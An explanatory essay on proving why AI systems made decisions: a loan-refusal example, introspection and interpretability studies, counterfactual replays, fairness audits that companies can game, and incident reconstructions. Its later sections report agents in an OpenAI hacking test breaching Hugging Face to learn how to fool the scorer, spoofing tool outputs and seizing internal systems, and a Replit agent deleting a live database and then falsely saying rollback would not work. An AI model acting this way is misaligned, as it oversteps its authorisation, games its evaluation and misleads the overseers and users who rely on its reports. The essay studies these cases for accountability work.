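When the woman complains, the bank's staff may paste her file into the model and ask why it recommended refusal. The model then runs again on the file and their question, and writes text that its training makes likely. This process does not ensure that the new text is based on the calculation behind the original recommendation. Someone who had read the file but never seen the model could write a similar explanation.

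Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Both methods give 95, so checking the explanation against the answer could not have shown that the model used a different method from the one it described.

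Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, tested 18 leading models and concluded that a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. If the model attributes the refusal to income, that may be a reasonable guide to how it would treat similar applicants. But predicting how it would treat them is a lower standard than establishing what caused one decision.

The bank also chooses the wording of the question, how many times to ask it and which reply to keep. "Was it her income?" could easily get a different reply from "Did her postcode count against her?" At the least, the bank should record the model version, the exact question and every reply, and ask before anyone has told the model what the complaint is about.

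### Testing whether models can report their internal states

A model might be able to report on its own processing directly, much as a person can report a headache. Under the definition in *Latent Introspection* (2026), which doesn't require consciousness, a report counts as introspection if an internal state causes it and outsiders couldn't make it without special access.

Researchers test this by planting a concept inside the model instead of in the prompt. They record the pattern of internal values for a concept such as "ocean", add it to the model's activity during another conversation, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean",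 and the model mentioned the ocean while denying that it detected anything: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm".

False alarms were rare. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports none in 100 trials without an injection in the production models. (A clean run of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

These figures give a rough idea of how much a denial is worth. Suppose that a model reports an influence 20% of the time when there is one and never when there isn't, and that before asking we think an influence is as likely as not. If the model then denies it, the probability is

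(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The model's denial lowers the probability that the postcode influenced the decision only from 50% to 44%. The real figure for a postcode could be better or worse, because in an actual loan decision nobody injects the postcode at an artificial strength or warns the model to look for it.

Positive reports have problems too. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the concept-injection experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected only 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials, so detection also depends on which concept researchers inject.

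*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* objects that these models may only notice that something is unusual, since they can't reliably tell a change to their internal values from a change to the prompt. *Latent Introspection*, however, reports that under every condition it tested, a model's choice among nine possible concepts carried some information about which one the researchers had injected. The amount ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits, and perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits. In a disputed decision, noticing something odd isn't enough, because the bank needs to know what the influence was.

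### Measuring the model's internal activity

An expert with access to a model's weights can examine the model directly instead of relying on its own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, and uses it to study what the reports of Anthropic's Claude models depend on.

The researchers measured how a small change in one layer's activations, *h*, affects the values at the final layer, now and later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer. They then compute a score for every word in the vocabulary:

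scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*W* is the model's own table for turning final values into words, norm rescales the values, and softmax turns the results into proportions. The highest-scoring words are those the current internal state makes the model likely to write at some point, though not necessarily here. The J-space is the part of the internal state that a few of these words can express. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal values.

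The lens can find steps that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the scores in turn, each at a later layer. Changing a step can also change the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" although the word isn't in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

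A swap is much better evidence of cause than anything the model writes. Suppose an expert removed the pattern for low income while the model processed the woman's file, and the recommendation changed to acceptance. The bank would then have real support for its stated reason.

Gurnee and colleagues also found why a model's report can be wrong about its behaviour. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the report depended on that pattern.

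In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. They then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but the line breaks stayed where they were. Its original answer was correct, but it came from a part of the computation that played no role in breaking the lines.

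These results come from small sets of passages (eight for language and eleven for line width) and from one company's models, but they limit what either side in the loan dispute can prove with the lens. If "postcode" appears, the woman's expert has shown that the concept was active, as "Spanish" was, but not that it affected the recommendation. The bank's expert can't rule out an effect just because the word is absent, since line width affected the text without appearing in the lens.

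The tool also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. In a test of 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question, only 76 gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. An expert who can choose the concept, the layers and the strength has some of the same freedom as a bank that chooses the reference group for SHAP. Both sides should agree on these settings before the test, and try the same intervention on other applicants' files to see how often it changes a recommendation for no relevant reason.

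### What a stated reason is worth as evidence

A model's chain of thought, or an explanation it gives on request, is best treated as testimony from the system under examination. Anyone with the complete text can check whether a chain of thought mentions an applicant's postcode, but the text can't prove that the postcode played no part in the decision.

A chain of thought that mentions the postcode deserves more attention than one that doesn't, because it gives an investigator a specific suspicion to test. If it contains the sentence "this area has many defaults", the investigator can, for example, run the model again with only the postcode changed. The sentence alone doesn't prove that the area decided the outcome.

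The woman can read only the letter, the bank may have the chain of thought, and perhaps only the provider has the weights. Several developers have shared raw chains of thought from internal models with METR for a pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access where an assessment calls for it. These arrangements are for safety evaluators, not for a rejected applicant's expert. A bank that wants to rely on a language model's reasons should therefore have a contract that requires the provider to supply the raw chain of thought, and to let a neutral expert test the weights if a dispute reaches court.

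## Testing a decision by running it again

The woman's expert doesn't need an explanation from anyone to test whether the postcode affected the decision. The expert runs the language model again on the recorded application, 200 times with the postcode and 200 times without it, and counts the refusals in each set. This test, called a counterfactual replay, checks only the change that the parties disagree about, whereas software that produces counterfactual explanations searches for any change that would have reversed the decision.

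The expert would need to run each version only once with the bank's old scoring model, but needs many runs with a language model because its recommendation can vary from run to run.

When the expert removes the postcode, she also has to remove the street name, the town and an officer's note about "this area", which may reveal the same information. Otherwise she will underestimate the postcode's effect. She should also try other postcodes, because leaving the field blank may itself change the output. Both sides should agree on the edits and the number of runs beforehand, because an expert who tries twenty edits can expect about one to look significant by chance.

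Suppose that 124 of the 200 replays with the postcode recommend refusal (62%), and 70 of the 200 without it do (35%). The difference is 27 percentage points, and its 95% interval, the usual allowance for chance, is

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.27 ± 0.09

or about 18 to 36 points. The bank can no longer claim that the model ignored the postcode.

### Whether the postcode caused this refusal

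The bank can accept this result and still say it would have refused her anyway, because the model recommended refusal 70 times when the postcode was left out.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the quantity in dispute. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the refusal would not have happened without the postcode, given that the postcode was there and the refusal did happen. Write *x* for a file with the postcode, *x′* for one without it, *y* for a refusal and *y′* for a loan. If nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, then

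max[0, *P*(*y*|*x*) − *P*(*y*|*x′*)] / *P*(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[*P*(*y*|*x*), *P*(*y′*|*x′*)] / *P*(*y*|*x*)

Here the lower bound is 0.27 / 0.62, or about 44%, and the upper bound is 0.62 / 0.62, or 100%.

The range is so wide because the expert knows only how often the model refuses with the postcode and without it, not how often the same random choices lead to a refusal both times. Suppose the model runs twice on each of 100 sets of random choices, and refuses 62 times with the postcode and 35 times without it. If the 35 sets are all among the 62, removing the postcode would have prevented 27 of the 62 refusals, or 44%. But 62 and 35 add up to less than 100, so the two groups may not overlap at all, in which case removing the postcode would have prevented all 62.

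The test therefore doesn't settle whether the postcode "more likely than not" caused the refusal. With 200 replays of each version, chance alone could put the lower bound anywhere from about 30% to 55%. More replays would make that bound more precise, but they would not close the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

The bounds depend on there being no confounding, meaning no other factor affects both whether the postcode is present and how the model responds. Replays meet this condition because the expert decides which runs include the postcode, but the bank's past decisions don't, since people in different postcodes also have different incomes. The replays must also use the same model, file and settings as the original run.

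If we also assume monotonicity, which here means that including the postcode never turns a refusal into a loan, the range shrinks to a single value. PN is then exactly 44%, which falls short of "more likely than not", so the bank wins. The woman's lawyer should therefore ask the bank to justify the assumption. The postcode might well count against her on most runs and in her favour on a few, for example if the model sometimes treats it as evidence of cheap rent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow the range.

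According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used the simpler test of whether the suspected cause at least doubles the risk. In the loan case the ratio is 0.62 / 0.35, or about 1.8, so the woman's claim would fail this test. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%. A ratio below 2 doesn't show that PN is below 50%, so a court that insists on doubling may reject a claim that is probably true.

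Their example of a lawsuit over a drug, which uses invented figures, shows the risk of judging one person's case by other people's. In a trial that assigned patients to treatment, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only about one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together, the two sets of data imply that terminally ill patients avoided the drug, and that it caused every death among those who chose to take it. The expert should replay the woman's own file, because an average over other applicants may not apply to her.

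### Replaying with the same random choices

If the bank logged the seed, the expert can ask the narrower question of what the model would have recommended without the postcode, given the same random numbers. This question has a definite answer, but it depends on how the software turns those numbers into words.

Suppose the model outputs only "refuse" or "lend", and the software picks one by drawing a number *u* between 0 and 1. Some programs list the options in a fixed order, and others put the most likely option first. Either way, the model refuses 62% of the time with the postcode and 35% of the time without it. Suppose also that the log recorded *u* = 0.20.

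| How the software lists the words | With the postcode | Without the postcode | Result for *u* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" always first | Refuse if *u* is below 0.62 | Refuse if *u* is below 0.35 | Refused both times |
| Likeliest word first | Refuse if *u* is below 0.62 | Lend if *u* is below 0.65 | Refused, then accepted |

The postcode made the difference for 44% of the draws that could have led to her refusal when the words were in the fixed order, and for all of them when the likeliest word came first. These are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range. The record therefore has to identify the sampling software as well as the seed. It also seems odd for legal causation to depend on the order in which a program lists words, so a court might prefer the range.

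*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguity by assuming a particular sampler, Gumbel-Max, which Token-DiFR also uses. Gumbel-Max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that if the model originally picked word A, and the edit makes A more likely relative to the alternatives, a replay with the same random numbers picks A again. The paper acknowledges that this property doesn't suit every application, and that two common ways of excluding unlikely words can break it.

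Chatzi and colleagues also point out that reusing the seed is not always enough. If the expert edits the middle of an answer and lets the model continue from there, the software would use the first random number for what was originally, say, the fortieth word. They therefore store the state of the random number generator at every word.

Researchers tested the method on two open models with 8 billion weights each. They took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one word in each, and had the model write the rest again. The new text was closer to the original when the model reused the original random numbers than when it used fresh ones. Small edits could still have large effects. When the researchers changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve, the story began the same way but ended with a reunion instead of a bitter loss.

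Another experiment more closely resembles a discrimination claim. The models invented people for a census, and the researchers replayed each person with a different sex or race. In one of the models, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two medians would have missed the effect.

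If the seed wasn't logged, an expert can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to infer which random numbers could have produced the text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that word-by-word replays of this kind always make the originally chosen word more likely. The method therefore favours the bank if that word was "refuse".

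### From one decision to thousands

When nobody can replay the disputed decision, or the replay is inconclusive, an auditor can still look for a pattern by running the model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one respect. She doesn't need to know the reason for any single decision.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. For each advertisement, they made four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview, with the temperature at zero to remove deliberate randomness. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

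Only pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953, and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is also larger than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap.

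Among the 443 pairs, changing a White name to a Black one lost some candidates an interview and gained one for others. An expert therefore can't assume monotonicity, meaning that a disputed item always pushes the model in the same direction.

A gap of two points is good evidence about the model but weak evidence about any one candidate, because the name made no difference in 94% of the pairs. Results vary with the audit's design. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models judged applications for jobs, loans and medical triage by rating them, answering yes or no, and ranking them in groups of four. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the choice between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the applicant's name. A company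 could therefore pick a format that makes its model look fair, so it is better for an auditor to use the format the company uses in practice.

### What can spoil a replay

The most common obstacle may be that the model no longer exists. Providers retire models, and a bank that rents one over the internet has no copy. A successor is a poor substitute because it may decide differently. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black names by 0.61 in 2024, and had no significant gap in 2026. Rerunning a decision on the newer model could therefore clear it even if the older model made it for a bad reason.

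The bank's contract should therefore require the provider to keep each retired model in working order for as long as customers can sue, or to deposit a copy with a neutral party. The copy must include the inference software and standing instructions. Someone should also run it once a year, since old weights may not work on new machines. Storage costs little compared with training. A provider may reasonably worry about theft, however, so the deposit agreement should specify who may run the copy and when.

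Missing context is harder to notice. If the bank kept the application but not the credit report, the expert is testing a different file from the one the model saw. She should start by replaying the record unchanged. If the model recommended refusing the woman in January but recommends refusal in only 2 of 200 unchanged replays, something is probably missing or different.

Agents are harder to rerun because their tools may have changed. A web search today won't return January's results, so the expert has to give the agent the recorded ones. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents. It keeps every logged step up to a chosen search, deletes one of the ten documents returned, and lets the agent continue. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, changes one step of a run and compares the outcomes of many continuations. But after the change, the agent may make a call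 it didn't make originally. The log has no result for that call, so the expert must simulate one, which the other side can challenge.

### When the auditor sees a different model

All these tests assume that the model being tested is the one that made the decisions. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access. Black-box access suits AI systems well because an auditor can question a model as often as she likes. The paper also holds that the answers are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee fails if the company treats the auditor differently from its customers.

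Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more. Their reasons include the following:

- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor's guesses about which ones matter limit what she finds.
- She can't separate the model from the filters around it, and so can't tell which of them produced a refusal.
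- A developer that knows the tests can change the answers to those questions and leave the fault in place.

They recommend white-box access to the model's weights and internal values, and "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and internal test results. One of their examples is a test for whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only ask the chatbot questions can only collect examples of its answers. If she can also examine the internal values and no classifier can recover the user's politics from them, she has much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. The same test would work for checking whether a model uses people's postcodes.

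Companies object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. They mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and those are presumably more sensitive than a bank's credit model.

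Companies have already interfered with outside scrutiny. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's public advertising library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, instead of checking its advertisers systematically.

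Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company might have to change to cheat a fairness audit. Suppose the auditor compares acceptance rates for two groups and tolerates a gap of ε. If the actual gap is *d* and the smaller group has *n* members, the company has to change at least (*d* − ε) · *n* answers. With 400 test applications split evenly between the groups and a gap one percentage point above the limit, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers.

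An auditor can hide check questions, whose true answers she already knows, among her tests. If the company can't recognise them, her chance of catching it follows the same formula as random checks on a provider's outputs. For two changes among 400 (*p* = 0.5%), five check questions give her about a 2.5% chance, and fifty give her about 22%. For the old scoring model, the refusals the bank has already emailed would make good check questions, because the email company has a record of them.

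The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, R²esPIR, makes it harder to choose which answers to change:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor draws 400 at random and reads those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which entries she reads.

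The company no longer knows which answers count, so it has to change many more to be confident of passing. In calculations on data about credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. That gain is not guaranteed, because it depends on the company making those extra changes, and one willing to take more risk could make fewer. A company could also answer all 2,000 with a fairer model, and then only the check questions would expose it.

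*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies on the auditor's idea of which answers are plausible, which works only if the company doesn't know what she expects. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that passes the audit with one model and then deploys another that matches the first only on the cases the auditor inspected. No finite list of cases can rule this out by itself.

### Committing to a model in advance

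The remedy is to tie the audit and the customers' decisions to the same model. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) aim for procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation applies an announced set of rules consistently to every case. They argue that publishing the source code doesn't achieve this, because people can still wonder whether the organisation used the published rule in their case. Publication may also reveal trade secrets or help people game the system.

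Cryptography can provide the assurance without publication. For the bank, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a commitment to the model, the cut-off and the sampling software.
2. The bank and an outside party each contribute a number to the seed, as the bank and the applicant do in ExpProof.
3. With each decision, the applicant receives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, run on her details with that seed, gives that result.
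4. The auditor demands the same proof for her own questions and checks that it refers to the same commitment.

If the bank shows the auditor a different model, the proof fails. The shared seed also stops the bank from rerunning the model until it gets the answer it wants. If the model would refuse an applicant on 35% of runs, a bank that was free to try five seeds would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of getting at least one refusal, which it could present as the model's decision. Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants have a similar reason to worry about the draw.

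A commitment also lets anyone check that the archived weights are the ones the bank used, but somebody still has to keep the archive.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule fair. A bank could prove that it applied the same model to everyone even if the model marked down everyone from the woman's postcode. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. The bank therefore also needs paired tests, and the commitment makes their results harder to dispute.

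A dishonest bank can also cheat before it commits, by choosing the most convenient of several equally accurate models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that this escapes most audits, because nobody has tampered with the chosen model, and an auditor who retrains it from the same code and data gets the same result. The paper suggests that the bank register its search plan in advance, with details such as how many models it will train and how it will choose among them. An auditor with the code and data can then check whether the deployed model came from that plan.

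## Reconstructing incidents after the fact

Replays, paired tests and commitments depend on preparations made before the dispute. After an accident, an investigator must work with whatever records survive, and the company under suspicion often holds most of them. For each incident below, the useful questions are who denied or didn't know something, which records existed and who wrote them, how long it took to find out who acted, and what nobody could prove.

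### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, on. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that he bent down for his phone while the car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn McGee. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations, according to Fortune (2025).

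To support this argument, the plaintiffs needed the car's data, which Tesla claimed it could not find. Their lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData (2025), quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that within minutes of opening a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, he found key data that the system had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the data.

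Deleting a file usually marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Even starting the unit could therefore have destroyed the evidence, and ITC.ua reports that the lawyers were warned of this. They obtained the original unit from the Florida Highway Patrol and arranged for work on it under controlled conditions.

This record came from Tesla's own software, not from a second writer. It still helped the plaintiffs because the police had the unit, so Tesla could not lose or alter the record. Tesla would also have had trouble dismissing data from its own software as a forgery.

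The confirmation of receipt is strong evidence against the claim that the data never reached Tesla, but it doesn't show whether employees hid the data or searched for it badly. The plaintiffs believe Tesla deceived them, according to The Spokesman-Review. The data also needed interpretation. Greentheonly made an annotated video of what he claims Autopilot registered before the crash, including a planned path straight through the truck. He didn't testify, but PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes the recovered data as key evidence.

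In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

The case was still before the court that autumn. The plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The recovered data showed that a record of the crash existed, but the parties still disagreed about who was at fault.

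### Finding the source of the Hugging Face attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the first problem was identifying who was responsible, rather than dealing with a denial. Agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

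Hugging Face had good records and rebuilt a timeline of the attack from about 17,600 logged events, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes. Commercial AI services were little help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The timeline showed what the intruder did but did not identify the model behind it.

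The agents were running inside OpenAI, as part of a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report in August that lists several occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity in the research environment | Traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
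| 5 July | An alert after an internal software store failed | Found that agents had taken over the store, then shut it down and preserved its storage |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Linked it to a test, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used | Contacted Hugging Face and compared records |

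The comparison produced three matches. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. The server name pointed to OpenAI, and the shared storage account made a coincidence very unlikely.

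OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source nine days after the attack began, but only one day after the alert on 19 July. If the two companies had compared server names when they spoke on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days earlier. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

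### What the agents' messages could prove

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relies mainly on a message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

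These figures depend on how complete the transcripts are. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample of the board and could trace only three to an author in these transcripts. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. The investigators warned that the set contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one.

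They then sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for their authors in the new set. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent or its script, leaving one unexplained. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong if it rests on this sample alone, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 extends down to about 94.6%. The check would also miss any agent that attacked without using the board, because such an agent would have left no messages there and OpenAI had selected the new transcripts by searching for the board's name.

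At least 96 of the transcripts were also wrong about what ran or what came back, because an agent had tampered with its tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but their first search for deception had missed them, and a careful forgery would be harder to spot. Agents may also have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then they had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to do so, although the investigators saw no successful deletion in the transcripts they had.

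The agents also had trouble attributing messages, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the board's text messages. The signatures did not identify the model or run behind a key. The investigators established authorship by tracing messages to transcripts instead.

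They also had to reconstruct the times, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they estimated that step 120 happened at 10:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long, which is wrong when a step involves a slow download, for example. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that they could check the method.

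Both sources came from OpenAI, which also set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 extracts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A stronger check would have compared the transcripts with Hugging Face's record of 17,600 events, which OpenAI did not write.

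### Why the agents joined the attack

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label the reasons that appeared in their chains of thought, allowing several per agent.

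| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to show which motive was stronger. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail. They also say they couldn't rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

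The agents' earlier behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check.

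As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, so a copied flag would have passed. Someone who considered only what would have helped the agents would therefore probably have dismissed the scorer as a motive. The chains of thought and messages revealed that the agents mistakenly assumed the check was on, which Hugging Face's logs could not have shown. This makes the investigators' account of the motive fairly convincing for the group, though not for any one agent.

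The agents' instructions help show what they were authorized to do. Each agent was told to use only the intended weakness, and one wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Nobody has explained why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators' remit excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour and whether the agents had also used the board to attack others.

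### The Medicare portal and the Replit database

The online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. Those two dates don't show whether the delay came from poor monitoring, a slow investigation or a decision to wait. The Hugging Face timeline is more detailed, with OpenAI's decisive alert coming six days after the attack ended and OpenAI needing one more day to trace the source and tell the victim.

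With a dated incident log, one could tell these possibilities apart. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

An access log on the portal could have shown the visit on the day it happened, including the account, the network address and the pages opened. But an automated visit through a valid account may look like any other, so staff might have had no reason to examine it. A log of the agent's outgoing connections would probably have given an earlier warning. Few AI agents have a legitimate reason to contact a government health portal, so an automatic search for government addresses could have flagged the connection the same day.

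Evidence can also be lost when notice is slow. If the portal kept its access logs for 60 days, the entry for 18 June would have been deleted on 17 August, more than three weeks before the notice arrived. If it kept them for 90 days, the government would have had six days to save the entry.

The Replit case of July 2025 was much simpler, because nobody doubted which system had acted. A coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. It then told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent's statement wasn't evidence about the backups, and a user who believed it might have given up or overwritten recoverable data. The rollback proved the statement false but did not show why the agent had made it.

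### An order of work for investigators

These cases suggest doing the work in the following order:

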